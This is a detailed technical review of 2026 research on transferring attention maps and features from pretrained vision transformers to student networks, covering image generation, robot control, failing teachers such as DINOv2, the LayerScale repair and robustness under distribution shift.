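HASTE drops the alignment losses because they help at first but later seem to hinder training. The researchers think this happens because the teacher learned to recognize images, so its features leave out much of the fine detail that a generator eventually has to produce. When they blurred the teacher's input images to remove fine detail, REPA's early benefit stayed almost the same, so the student evidently takes coarse structure from the teacher.

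To find the turning point, they measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the feature loss and the denoising loss. If it is positive, a step that reduces one loss also tends to reduce the other, and if it is negative, the losses conflict. With little noise in the image, the cosine was at most 0.07 after 100,000 steps and reached −0.49 after 4 million. A cosine of 0.07 is an angle of 86 degrees, so the gradients were almost perpendicular from the start, although the paper describes a change from agreement to conflict. Up to 600,000 steps, the values vary between about −0.12 and 0.07 without a clear turning point. In practice, the researchers stopped at a fixed step. They didn't measure the angle for the attention loss alone.

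Image quality is the better argument for stopping. After 100 epochs, the stopped run had an FID of 5.3, compared with 8.1 for the run that kept both losses. After 80 epochs, however, the stopped run was worse, at 7.3 compared with 5.5. FID changed by about two points or more between these checkpoints in both runs, so differences of a point or less after 100 epochs, including those between matching features, maps and both, are uncertain. The ablation also has no run that matches only maps or only features and then stops, so how much the maps contributed to the final 5.3 is unknown.

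Later work on feature alignment supports stopping early. In *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) stop aligning when the student's features no longer move closer to the teacher's, and report better FID than HASTE on a small model. They accept that the gradient angle may indicate when to stop, but find that it doesn't indicate which layers to align.

### Robot control

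Researchers have also used attention maps to improve networks that already have pretrained weights. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model to match the attention maps of VGGT, a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. It replaced the KL divergence with a measure of how far attention weight would have to move across the image to turn one map into the other. This measure penalizes slightly misplaced attention less than attention that is far off.

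One experiment compared three training targets from the same teacher, VGGT, on simulated robot tasks with altered cameras, lighting and backgrounds. The robot succeeded in 78.2% of trials after matching VGGT's features, 83.9% after matching the dot products between its features, and 86.6% after matching its attention maps. Maps had the largest advantage over features when camera positions changed (90.4% against 57.2%) and the next largest when images were noisy (96.0% against 70.1%). When instructions were reworded, maps did worse than features (77.4% against 93.3%). The student's maps are computed with learned query and key projections that seem to exist only for the comparison with the teacher. If so, the loss shapes the student's features and only indirectly affects the attention the student uses to process its input.

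The benefit also depends on the student. In *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same attention-map method, again with VGGT as the teacher, to π0.5, a stronger robot model. Average success fell from 71.1% to 64.1%, and three feature-matching methods didn't help either. The researchers also measured whether situations that a network represents as similar call for similar movements. π0.5 did better on this than VGGT even before any alignment. They think matching VGGT therefore moved π0.5 towards a representation less useful for choosing movements than its own.

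## May 2026: teachers whose attention does not transfer

In May 2026, Qin and colleagues repeated attention transfer with 20 pretrained networks from 11 families. Seven families helped the student classifier, and four left it less accurate than one trained from scratch. DINOv2 was among the four, although its attention maps had sped up the training of an image generator.

Each teacher was a ViT-T, ViT-S or ViT-B, and its student was a randomly initialized plain vision transformer of the same size. The student trained on ImageNet-1K for 20 epochs, with either Attention Copy or Attention Distillation at λ = 3. The researchers ran every experiment with three random seeds. They shortened the schedule, halved the batch size and used weaker drop path, but otherwise mostly kept the settings of Li and colleagues. They didn't tune the settings for any teacher.

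The families that helped were DeiT, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP2 and SAM. iBOT adds masked prediction to DINO's objective, SigLIP2 learns from images and their captions, and SAM (Segment Anything) outlines objects in photographs. The families that hurt were DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers (spare tokens added to the input), CLIP and BEiTv2. Whether a teacher helped or hurt was the same across both methods and all three seeds. The largest gain was 13.9 points, from copying a DeiT ViT-T, and the largest loss was 5.1 points, from copying a DINOv2 ViT-B with registers.

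For ViT-S, training from scratch gave 63.1%, and the teachers changed this by the following number of points:

| Teacher | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | +12.2 | +12.4 |
| iBOT | +11.9 | +12.1 |
| DINO | +11.1 | +12.0 |
| MoCo-v3 | +4.8 | +7.5 |
| DINOv2 with registers | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| DINOv2 | −3.2 | −1.5 |

The standard deviations across seeds are at most 0.17 points, so even the loss of 0.9 is very unlikely to be chance.

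### What a gain means after 20 epochs

The 63.1% baseline is far below the 79.8% that Trockman and Kolter's ViT-S with default initialization reached from scratch in 300 epochs. DeiT's distilled student reaches 75.6% after 20 epochs, so it is still less accurate than a ViT-S trained for longer without a teacher. The ViT-B baseline is 69.0%, compared with the 82.5% that Li and colleagues report for a ViT-B trained from scratch.

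The 2024 students trained for 100 epochs with copying and 200 with distillation. They saw five to ten times as many images as students in the new benchmark and trained for roughly 63,000 and 125,000 steps, compared with 25,000. In a run as short as the new benchmark's, anything that helps early on produces a large gain. Distilling MAE's maps into a ViT-B added 8.1 points in the new benchmark and 0.9 in 2024. DINO's maps added 11 or 12 points to a ViT-S in the new benchmark, but in the longer 2024 runs with ViT-B they changed accuracy by −0.2 (copying) and +0.3 (distillation).

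A family can therefore count as successful because its students learn faster, even if their final accuracy would hardly change. The benchmark also compares students only with networks trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap to fine-tuning each teacher closes.

To check whether students that started slowly would catch up, Qin and colleagues extended distillation to 100 epochs for four ViT-S teachers. The students of both DINOv2 versions stayed below the baseline throughout. After 100 epochs, they scored 2.5 and 2.4 points below it on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's own test images. The students of DeiT and DINO scored 5.5 and 6.0 points above it, about half their advantage on the ordinary test images after 20 epochs. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but it suggests that the benefit from DeiT and DINO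 shrinks with longer training while the harm from DINOv2 persists.

The losses also appear on other data. On three test sets with more unusual images, both DINOv2 students were 2.6 to 3.7 points below the baseline after 100 epochs. On iNaturalist, they were 1.2 to 2.2 points below it after 20 epochs. These tests cover only DINOv2 and its variant with registers, so it is unknown whether students of CLIP and BEiTv2 would catch up.

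### Looking for the harm inside DINOv2

Qin and colleagues next tried to find the part of DINOv2's attention that does the damage. They transferred the queries, keys or values alone, and compared DINOv2 with DeiT:

| What the student receives | DeiT-S, copied | DeiT-S, distilled | DINOv2-S, copied | DINOv2-S, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 78.1% | 77.0% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Keys | 78.7% | 76.7% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
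| Values | 78.4% | 78.0% | 47.3% | 54.9% |
| Attention map | 75.3% | 75.6% | 59.9% | 61.7% |

With DeiT as the teacher, every part helps more than the attention map, as expected when the teacher's features already suit the task. DINOv2's parts all do more harm than its map. Copying its values is by far the worst, scoring 15.8 points below training from scratch.

The researchers conclude that the failure lies in the "attention-routing channel". The result for values doesn't fit this description well, because values are features, so the trouble with DINOv2 isn't confined to how information moves between tokens. Nor are DINOv2's weights a problem in general, since starting the student's MLPs from them raised its accuracy.

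Transferring attention from only some layers of DINOv2-S left the student below the baseline, however many layers the researchers included and whether they started from the bottom or the top. The top layers did more harm than the bottom ones, whereas with MAE in 2024 the top layers had helped most.

### Three components missing from the student

According to Qin and colleagues, the networks in the failing families all contain components that the plain vision transformer lacks. DINOv2, with or without registers, has LayerScale. CLIP has an extra layer normalization, and BEiTv2 has both LayerScale and relative position bias. They list no such components for the seven successful families.

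LayerScale is a vector γ of learned numbers, one for each entry of a token. It multiplies the output of a block before the network adds that output to the residual stream:

X′ = X + γ ⊙ Attention(Norm(X))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A second vector scales the MLP's output in the same way. If every entry of γ is 0.01, a block changes the tokens only slightly. LayerScale first appeared in CaiT, a 2021 network, as a way to stabilize the training of very deep vision transformers.

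CLIP applies its extra normalization, which the paper calls PreLayerNorm, once, to the tokens entering the first layer. A plain vision transformer normalizes the input of each block but adds the block's output to the unnormalized tokens. So CLIP, unlike a plain network, fixes the size of the tokens at the start of the residual stream.

Relative position bias acts inside the attention map itself. The network learns a number for every possible offset between two patches, such as "two to the left and one up", and adds it to the score before the softmax:

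softmax(QK^T + B)

Suppose a token's scores against three tokens are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, which gives the attention weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Adding a bias of 1.25 for the second token's position changes the weights to about (0.47, 0.46, 0.07). A student with BEiTv2's queries and keys but not its bias would compute different maps.

### The repair

If the missing components cause the failure, adding them to the student should fix it. Qin and colleagues gave each student the components of its teacher's family, newly initialized rather than copied from the trained teacher. Both copying and distillation then beat training from scratch for all four families. With DINOv2-S, copying went from 3.2 points below training from scratch to 13.7 above it, and distillation went from 1.5 below to 10.2 above. With DINOv2-B, distillation went from 2.3 below to 9.5 above.

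The components don't help a student without a teacher. After 20 epochs from scratch, they lower accuracy:

| Student trained from scratch | Plain | With added components |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S with DINOv2's component | 63.1% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B with CLIP's component | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| ViT-B with BEiTv2's components | 69.0% | 66.3% |

Without this control, the gains could have come simply from the repair making the student a better network. The choice of baseline also affects the size of the gains, which the researchers measure against a baseline with the same architecture. For copying, the gain is 13.7 points over a baseline of 60.1%. The resulting 73.8% is 10.7 points above the plain student trained from scratch. For distillation, the advantage over the plain student is 7.2 points. Copying from the repaired DINOv2-S therefore works about as well as copying from DINO, whose student reaches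 74.2%.

BEiTv2 has two components, so the researchers could add them separately to a ViT-B:

| Added to the student | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4.5 | −1.7 |
| LayerScale | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Relative position bias | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| Both | +17.9 | +10.2 |

Each component alone reduces the loss, but only the two together produce a gain. The researchers say this supports their view that the student needs the whole architectural setting in which the teacher learned its attention.

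### The last three layers

To explain why the components matter, Qin and colleagues measured how closely the distilled students' attention maps follow the teachers'. For DINOv2-S, CLIP-B and BEiTv2-B, the KL divergence between the teacher's maps and a plain student's is close to zero in the early layers and jumps in the last three of the twelve. In students with the added components, it stays low in every layer. The researchers conclude that a plain student computes attention differently from these teachers and so can't match their maps in the late layers.

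This would account for the harm if the late layers were its source. A later version of the paper includes several attempts to deal with those layers while keeping the plain student:

| DINOv2-S, change from training from scratch | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 layers | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| First 9 layers, the last 3 free | −3.7 | −3.2 |
| First 9 layers, the ninth map reused in the last 3 | +0.8 | −5.4 |
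| All 12 layers, the last 3 weighted 10 times as much | not applicable | −8.6 |
| All 12 layers, LayerScale added | +13.7 | +10.2 |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the explanation. A student that follows only the first nine layers avoids every map it can't match, yet it does worse than one that follows all twelve, and for distillation the loss doubles. The early maps alone are enough to hurt the student's performance, although it reproduces them almost perfectly when it distills all twelve layers.

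Copying raises a similar difficulty. If a student uses the teacher's maps directly, the divergence is zero in every layer whatever the student's architecture, so a failure to match can't explain why copying fails. In the paper's introduction, the researchers write instead that what matters is whether the student can use the teacher's patterns once it has matched them. That explanation fits both the nine-layer result and the losses under copying. The jump in the last three layers then looks like a symptom of a student that trains badly. It would help to know whether the maps of DeiT or DINO produce a smaller jump, since the published curves cover only failing families.

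When the student copied the teacher's maps, reusing the ninth map in place of the later ones removed the loss, but the student only did about as well as one trained from scratch. DINOv2's late maps therefore do some harm to a plain student, but the earlier maps don't help it even when the late ones are replaced.

### Loss function, pretraining and the quality of the maps

Qin and colleagues also tested explanations unrelated to architecture. One is that cross-entropy is a poor way to compare these teachers' maps with the student's. They replaced it with the mean squared error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the sum of absolute differences, and varied λ for each. With every loss, a larger λ always raised accuracy when the teacher was DeiT or DINO and always lowered it when the teacher was either version of DINOv2. The choice of loss is therefore very unlikely to be the cause. Copying also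 fails with the same teachers, even though it uses no matching loss.

They kept fixed the learning rate, the schedule and the warmup (the first epochs, in which the learning rate rises), because changing these would also change the baseline. But a new baseline would take only one more set of runs. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the failing teachers need different settings from the ones Li and colleagues chose for MAE.

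The researchers checked whether pretraining could explain the failures by looking for teachers with similar pretraining whose attention does transfer. Self-distillation does not explain DINOv2's failure, because DINO learned the same way and its maps help. Similarly, SigLIP2 learned from captions, as CLIP did, and MAE and iBOT predict masked patches, as BEiTv2 does. SAM, like DINOv2, was pretrained on images from outside ImageNet. The researchers also resized DINOv2's patch projection from 14-pixel to 16-pixel patches, which might have damaged it, but CLIP already had 16-pixel patches and fails too.

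Attention sinks, tokens that draw a large part of the attention whatever they contain, were another possible explanation for the failed transfer. DINOv2 develops strong sinks, but DeiT has them too. DINOv2 with registers is probably the better counterexample. Registers are meant to keep sinks out of the image patches, but at ViT-S under copying, the version with registers does no better than the original, to within a few tenths of a point.

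Each counterexample rules out a property as a sufficient cause by itself, but not combinations of properties. For instance, DINOv2 shares its two objectives with iBOT but differs in data, scale and many training details, as well as in its use of LayerScale.

The failing teachers might also simply have worse maps. To measure this, the researchers averaged the class token's attention over the heads of a layer, turned the strongest regions into boxes, and checked how well the boxes fit the labelled objects in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The score is the percentage of images with a good enough box, averaged over three levels of strictness:

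| Layer | DINO-B | DINOv2-B | CLIP-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.8% | 70.1% | 58.2% | 64.1% |
| 11 | 81.1% | 82.7% | 65.1% | 56.8% |
| 12 | 79.9% | 69.8% | 68.9% | 51.6% |

DeiT's last-layer attention maps locate objects worst, although DeiT is among the best teachers, and DINOv2's do fairly well. Adding the missing components also did not consistently change the score of the students' maps. A map's usefulness for transfer evidently does not come from locating the object. But this measure is narrow, because it uses a single row of each map and averages the heads. Li and colleagues found that copying maps averaged over heads loses 2.9 points, so the measure misses some of what a student needs.

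### What LayerScale can and can't change

The researchers list extra components in four of the eleven families, and only those four fail. An unrelated property shared by four families would match the failures by chance once in 330 times. That figure overstates the evidence for an architectural cause, because two of the four families are versions of DINOv2 and the researchers looked for the components after they knew which teachers had failed. The repair is better evidence because it is an intervention.

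It is less clear what the repair shows. LayerScale adds nothing to what a vision transformer can compute. The attention block ends with the output projection W_o, so if Z stands for the combined outputs of the heads,

(ZW_o) diag(γ) = Z(W_o diag(γ)).

Here diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal. Multiplying the block's output by γ is equivalent to changing its output projection, and the last linear layer of the MLP can absorb its own scale in the same way. Anyone could therefore rewrite a trained DINOv2 as a plain vision transformer, without LayerScale, that computes exactly the same maps for every image. That network would have no native components under the paper's classification, but a plain student that copied its maps would presumably still lose 3.2 points.

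A plain student could therefore in principle match all of DINOv2's maps exactly. The architecture doesn't force the divergence in the last three layers, which is a failure of training. LayerScale affects training by setting how much each block adds to the tokens at the start and how fast that amount can grow. CLIP's extra normalization sets the size of the tokens to which the blocks add their outputs, so it also affects how large those outputs are relative to the tokens. Relative position bias, by contrast, changes the maps that a student can compute from given queries and keys.

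The diffusion transformer that did benefit from DINOv2's maps fits this reading. This type of transformer multiplies each block's output by a learned gate that starts at zero, much like a small γ. If the balance between the blocks and the residual stream is what matters, a plain student with smaller initial output projections and suitable learning rates might learn from DINOv2 without any new component. The most useful experiments would vary the learning rate and the size of the initial weights.

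Qin and colleagues applied the repair only to the four failing families, so they also lack a control that adds LayerScale to students of teachers without it, such as DINO or DeiT. If those students learned more with LayerScale, the component would be helping students use copied attention in general, and matching the teacher would explain little of the benefit. If they did worse, the mismatch explanation would be much stronger.

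### SAM, registers and FLIP

The list of components may also be incomplete. Qin and colleagues list none for SAM, but SAM's released image encoder adds learned relative-position terms to its attention scores and, in most layers, restricts attention to windows of 14 by 14 patches. The windows make no difference for a 224-pixel image because its whole grid fits into one. The relative-position terms still affect attention, and they have much the same role as the bias in BEiTv2, which the researchers found indispensable.

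If SAM computed its maps with the relative positions in place, its attention helps a plain student despite the extra component, which would be a direct exception to the rule. If the researchers instead loaded SAM's weights into a plain vision transformer, the maps weren't SAM's own, and the result is only weak evidence about SAM. Their claim needs either an explanation of why SAM's relative positions are harmless or a different description of what the failing teachers share.

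Registers are also an awkward case. The plain student has none, so they are a native component, in the ordinary sense of the term, of the DINOv2 version that includes them. The repair for that version worked even though it added only LayerScale, so a student evidently doesn't need everything its teacher had.

The results for FLIP support the explanation. FLIP learns from captions as CLIP does, but it omits CLIP's extra layer normalization. In the 2024 experiments, copying FLIP's maps into a plain ViT-L closed 82% of the gap to fine-tuning. FLIP and CLIP also differ in their data, their size and the masking of images during pretraining, but they are more closely matched than most of the teachers in the benchmark.

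### What the students copied

The benchmark's copying results also depend on what the student received, which the paper describes inconsistently. Qin and colleagues define Attention Copy as loading the teacher's attention projection weights into the student and freezing them. In 2024 the term meant using the attention maps the teacher had computed, which frozen weights wouldn't reproduce in a student with its own tokens. Yet elsewhere they treat the student's maps under copying as identical to the teacher's by construction.

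The BEiTv2 results fit frozen weights much better than finished maps, which can't have produced them. Finished maps already include the effect of the relative position bias, and a student that used them would ignore its own scores, so adding the bias to the student would have no effect. But adding it to a student that already had LayerScale changed the result from −2.1 to +17.9 points.

A comparison with DeiT-S suggests the opposite. When the researchers loaded DeiT's attention blocks into a student and then trained all of its weights, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, compared with 12.2 for Attention Copy. If both experiments loaded the same weights, freezing them worked far better than training them. That would be surprising, but the experiments have different baselines and probably different training recipes.

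Both results would fit a procedure in which the student takes the teacher's queries and keys for each image and computes the attention map itself, adding its own bias if it has one. For DeiT, DINOv2 and CLIP, this gives the teacher's exact maps. For BEiTv2, it gives the wrong maps unless the student learns a suitable bias. But the repaired BEiTv2 student's accuracy is hard to explain if the teacher passes on only routing. The student gained 17.9 points over 66.3%, which puts it at 84.2% after 20 epochs, while the 2024 student of the same size that copied MAE's maps reached 82.0% after 100. BEiTv2's maps may be unusually good, or the student may also have received some of its features.

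The group's next paper, *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the matter, because it describes the earlier work in one place as copying attention maps and in another as copying weights. In their own experiments, they copied weights, loading the query, key and value matrices of five successful ViT-B teachers, including DeiT and MAE, into networks with linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a formula that needs less computation. Across four such formulas, results on ImageNet ranged from 1.6 points below random initialization to 0.8 points above it. Copied weights, at least, help little when the student computes attention differently, although these networks trained for 300 epochs or more, by which time any head start would have mostly disappeared.

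Qin and colleagues say they will release their code on publication. The code should show what the student copies and whether every teacher in the benchmark ran with its own components. If a script dropped DINOv2's trained LayerScale values when loading the weights, the attention maps themselves would be wrong. The distillation results are the safer basis for the claim that some teachers' attention doesn't transfer, because they show the same split between families and don't depend on the definition of copying.

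### The experiment with matched teachers

All of this evidence comes from changing the student. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive experiment would change the teacher, by pretraining two networks on the same data with the same objective, one with the native components and one without, and transferring the attention of each to a plain student. If their explanation is right, only the plain teacher's attention would help. They also propose the reverse test of adding LayerScale to a successful family such as DINO before pretraining, which should make its attention transfer fail.

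They leave this to future work because the pretraining data of DINOv2 and CLIP isn't public, so the experiments would have to be smaller. That obstacle doesn't apply to BEiTv2, which they list as pretrained on ImageNet-1K. An easier check would use DeiT III, a later version of DeiT with public weights, which was trained on ImageNet's labels and has LayerScale in its network. If its attention harmed a plain student as DINOv2's does, architecture would be a much more convincing cause, because the original DeiT's attention gives some of the largest gains in the benchmark. If it helped, the reason for DINOv2's failure would have to be something else about its pretraining, and the repair would show only that a different student can learn from DINOv2's maps.

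## August 2026: does attention transfer lose robustness?

A distilled ViT-L matches a fine-tuned one on ImageNet's test photographs but is less accurate on images that differ from them. Li and colleagues found this in 2024 by testing trained networks on four other image collections without further training. Researchers call a difference between training and test images a distribution shift, and they call a network robust if its accuracy drops little under such a shift.

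All four collections use ImageNet's classes:

- ImageNet-V2, as before, contains new photographs like those in ImageNet's own test set.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 classes, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs of 200 classes, all of which ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, misclassified.

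The percentages in brackets are shares of the gap closed.

| Test set | From scratch | Fine-tuning | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 32.0% | 56.5% | 48.9% (69%) | 54.3% (91%) |
| ImageNet-R | 51.9% | 59.6% | 57.5% (73%) | 56.8% (64%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.0% | 45.2% | 43.1% (71%) | 42.9% (68%) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 76.4% | 75.5% (78%) | 75.9% (88%) |

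The distilled student trails the fine-tuned model by 0.5 to 2.8 points on shifted images, although Li and colleagues report the same ImageNet accuracy for both. They infer that attention maps don't explain all of the robustness, and that MAE's features help on shifted images even when they aren't needed on ordinary ones. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues had found in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) that MAE models are somewhat more robust than other networks pretrained on ImageNet, but had left the cause open.

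The gap on ImageNet-A is weaker evidence than it looks. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 networks and found that, among those more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet goes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. In the 2024 results, fine-tuning beats training from scratch by 2.7 points on ImageNet and 24.5 points on ImageNet-A, a ratio of about nine to one. The 2.2-point gap on ImageNet-A therefore corresponds to only a quarter of a point on ImageNet, which could easily be chance. By the same calculation, the gaps on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch each correspond to about one point on ImageNet, so they are harder to dismiss.

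It is also slightly unclear whether the two networks were equally accurate, because the student may have trained with the usual λ = 1, which gave 85.3% instead of 85.7%. That 0.4-point deficit would account for the gaps on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2, but for less than half of those on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

Copying shows less sign of an extra loss of robustness. It closes 78% of the gap on ImageNet and 69% to 78% on the shifted sets, so its lower accuracy on the shifted sets is roughly what its lower ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

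### Two definitions of effective robustness

A more accurate network usually does better on shifted images too, so researchers try to separate robustness from accuracy. Taori and colleagues fit a curve β to many ordinary networks, which predicts a network's accuracy on the shifted test set from its accuracy on the standard one. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network beats the prediction:

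ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_standard)

The curve becomes a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on a suitable nonlinear scale. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) shows that a line fits better on such a scale than on plain percentages, especially when the networks' accuracies cover a wide range.

Ponnock uses the same term for a simpler quantity, the ratio acc_shifted / acc_standard, with both accuracies measured on the same classes. A ratio of 0.49 means the network's accuracy on the shifted images is 49% of its accuracy on the standard images.

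The definitions can rank two networks differently unless both have the same standard accuracy. Suppose ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy get 40% on some shifted set, and those with 90% get 50%. If a network's standard accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and its shifted accuracy rises from 40% to 48%, its ratio increases from 0.50 to 0.53, but it drops from the line to two points below it.

### A smaller study with three seeds

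Ponnock trained ViT-S networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset with about a tenth of ImageNet's photographs. The teacher was a single ViT-S pretrained with MAE on the same subset. Nine main runs compared training from scratch, fine-tuning and Attention Distillation, with three random seeds per method. Distillation covered all 12 layers, with the same strength per layer as λ = 3 in Li and colleagues' code. Ponnock confirmed this match by comparing gradients.

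Before training any networks, Ponnock preregistered the three conditions, the predictions, the stopping rule and a threshold of 0.01 for a meaningful gap in effective robustness. A run stopped early if accuracy on the validation images failed to rise by 0.1 points for 25 epochs. Otherwise it continued to the end of its schedule, which was 300 epochs for randomly initialized networks and 200 for fine-tuned ones.

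The stopping rule worked badly for distillation. Accuracy on the 5,000 validation images fluctuated by about 0.4 points from one test to the next, while the underlying improvement was slow, so chance largely decided when a run ended. The three distilled students stopped at epochs 145, 220 and 290. Ponnock then repeated their runs with the rule switched off, a step added to the plan before any of its results existed. The repeats matched the original accuracies exactly up to each stopping point, so they show what the same students would have reached without the rule.

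| Method | Accuracy of the three seeds | Mean | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 85.0%, 85.0%, 84.6% | 84.9% | 0% |
| Distillation, stopped early | 82.5%, 86.1%, 88.0% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Distillation, completed | 88.5%, 87.9%, 88.3% | 88.2% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning | 89.2%, 89.0%, 89.3% | 89.1% | 100% |

The completed runs replicate the main accuracy result from 2024 on a small scale. The three methods' ranges don't overlap, so both the benefit of distillation and its remaining shortfall from fine-tuning are larger than the variation between seeds. Distillation closed 79% of the gap, less than the full match that Li and colleagues reported for ViT-L, but their student could form its own attention maps in the top six layers. When they distilled all 24 layers at λ = 1, they closed 78% of the gap.

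### How closely the student's maps follow the teacher's

The distilled students copied the teacher's attention closely, so a poor copy cannot explain a loss of robustness. On images that neither network had trained on, Ponnock measured a KL divergence of 0.017 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the students, against 1.65 for the fine-tuned models. If a teacher's row is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a student's row of (0.61, 0.26, 0.13) gives a divergence of about 0.018, while (0.05, 0.20, 0.75) gives 1.65.

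No layer in any seed exceeds 0.042, so the match is close in every layer as well as on average. The small remaining differences are mostly in the class token's rows in the deepest layers, where the classification loss affects attention most directly.

The networks trained from scratch are 2.15 nats from the teacher. That figure probably overstates the difference, because their heads need not be in the same order as the teacher's. The fine-tuned models' distance of 1.65 nats is more meaningful, because they start with the teacher's weights and therefore with its heads in the same order. Their routing still ends up very different from the teacher's.

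### The gap shrinks when training is completed

When the stopping rule ended the runs, the distilled students were less robust than the fine-tuned models in every seed. Completing the schedules removed most of the difference. The gaps below are in the ratio form, averaged over the four test sets, with 95% intervals in brackets for the variation from sampling test images.

| Distilled run stopped at | Gap when stopped | Gap when completed |
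|---|---|---|
| Epoch 145 | 0.058 (0.045 to 0.070) | 0.004 (−0.006 to 0.015) |
| Epoch 220 | 0.032 (0.021 to 0.044) | 0.001 (−0.010 to 0.012) |
| Epoch 290 | 0.018 (0.007 to 0.029) | 0.011 (0.000 to 0.022) |

With training completed, two of the gaps are below the 0.01 threshold and the third is just above it. Ponnock concludes that the gap at the stopping points came largely from unfinished training.

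The learning rate helps to explain why the interruptions lowered accuracy and robustness so much. It falls gradually over the schedule, and a network usually gains a good deal of accuracy as the rate approaches zero. The run that stopped at epoch 145 was still at 59% of its peak learning rate, and finishing it added 6.0 points of accuracy and 0.053 of effective robustness. The run that stopped at epoch 290 was at only 1.3% of its peak, and finishing it added 0.3 points of accuracy and 0.007 of effective robustness.

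### Which settles first: attention, accuracy or robustness

Ponnock describes three stages within a single distilled run. Attention settles first. Its average divergence from the teacher's maps falls from 1.67 to 0.03 by epoch 40, and a measure of how alike the rows of each map are reaches its final value by epoch 24. Accuracy reaches 93% of its final value by epoch 119, and robustness peaks last, at epoch 294.

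There is good evidence that the student's attention maps settle early. They hardly change after about epoch 40, so nearly all its later gains in accuracy and robustness must come from features it learns itself rather than from changes in routing.

The order of the other two is less certain. By epoch 119, robustness had already reached 89% of its final value and accuracy 93%, and accuracy also peaked at epoch 294. Effective robustness rose faster than accuracy from epoch 119 to 174 (0.035, against 1.2 points), but accuracy rose faster after that (4.8 points, against 0.018). Over the whole period from epoch 119, the two rose by similar amounts.

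The result also depends on how robustness is defined. Across 15 distilled runs, including 12 with an extra penalty on the attention, the ratio rises with the stopping epoch (correlation 0.98). When Ponnock later recalculated robustness relative to a fitted line, the correlation was negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which networks defined the line. Students that trained longer did better on shifted images, but by less than their gain in ordinary accuracy predicted.

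The fitted line also reverses two of the gaps at the stopping points. The students that stopped at epochs 145 and 220 are now ahead of fine-tuning, and only the one that stopped at epoch 290 is still behind. That student had almost completed its schedule, so under this definition a gap may well exist after full training. Ponnock doesn't report fitted-line gaps for the completed runs, and warns that 24 networks with such similar accuracy are too few to fit the line reliably.

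Comparing equally accurate networks avoids having to choose a definition of robustness. Ponnock could make this comparison because the study saved each network every five epochs. At the highest accuracy both methods reached, about 88%, the fine-tuned network was more robust by 0.004 and 0.005 in two seeds and less robust by 0.003 in the third. These differences are within the measurement noise for a single pair, which is 0.005 to 0.01, so there is no sign of a gap. This is the study's best evidence that distillation loses little robustness at this scale.

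The fine-tuned networks in that comparison were 75% to 82% of the way through their schedules. In the one case where Ponnock measured this effect, a fine-tuned network partway through a long schedule was 0.020 more robust than an equally accurate one at the end of a short schedule. An unfinished schedule would therefore more likely exaggerate fine-tuning's lead than hide it.

### Making the rows of the attention maps less alike

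The results so far come from observing networks that differ in both routing and features. Ponnock also deliberately changed the students' attention, using a penalty from *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023). Guo, Stutz and Schiele had noticed that all tokens in a vision transformer tend to read from the same few tokens, and that image noise can change which ones. They reasoned that a network would be more robust if its tokens read from different places.

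The penalty measures how similar each row of a map is to the average row:

L = (1/N) Σ_i cos(Â_i, Ā)

N is the number of tokens, Â_i is row i with very small weights set to zero, and Ā is the average of these rows. If all rows are the same, L is 1. For the two rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the average is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and L is about 0.82. Adding the penalty raised the accuracy of two architectures by about 2 points on ImageNet-A and by 1.1 and 1.5 points on ImageNet-R.

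Distilled students already do well on this measure. Their rows have an average similarity of 0.468, almost the same as the teacher's, compared with 0.513 for fine-tuned models and 0.584 for models trained from scratch. Ponnock had predicted that lowering the similarity further would bring the students' robustness closer to that of fine-tuned models.

Twelve more runs tested this, with four strengths of the penalty and three seeds each. The strongest penalty lowered the similarity by 0.025, about half the distance between distilled and fine-tuned networks. It left other properties nearly unchanged, including how concentrated each row is and how closely the maps follow the teacher's. Ponnock then compared robustness with and without the penalty at equal accuracy, once at each seed's own level and once at a common level of about 82.5%:

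| Penalty strength | Change in row similarity | Change in robustness, own level | Change in robustness, common level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.003 | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| 0.3 | −0.004 | +0.008 | +0.008 |
| 1.0 | −0.010 | +0.002 | −0.004 |
| 3.0 | −0.025 | 0.000 | −0.006 |

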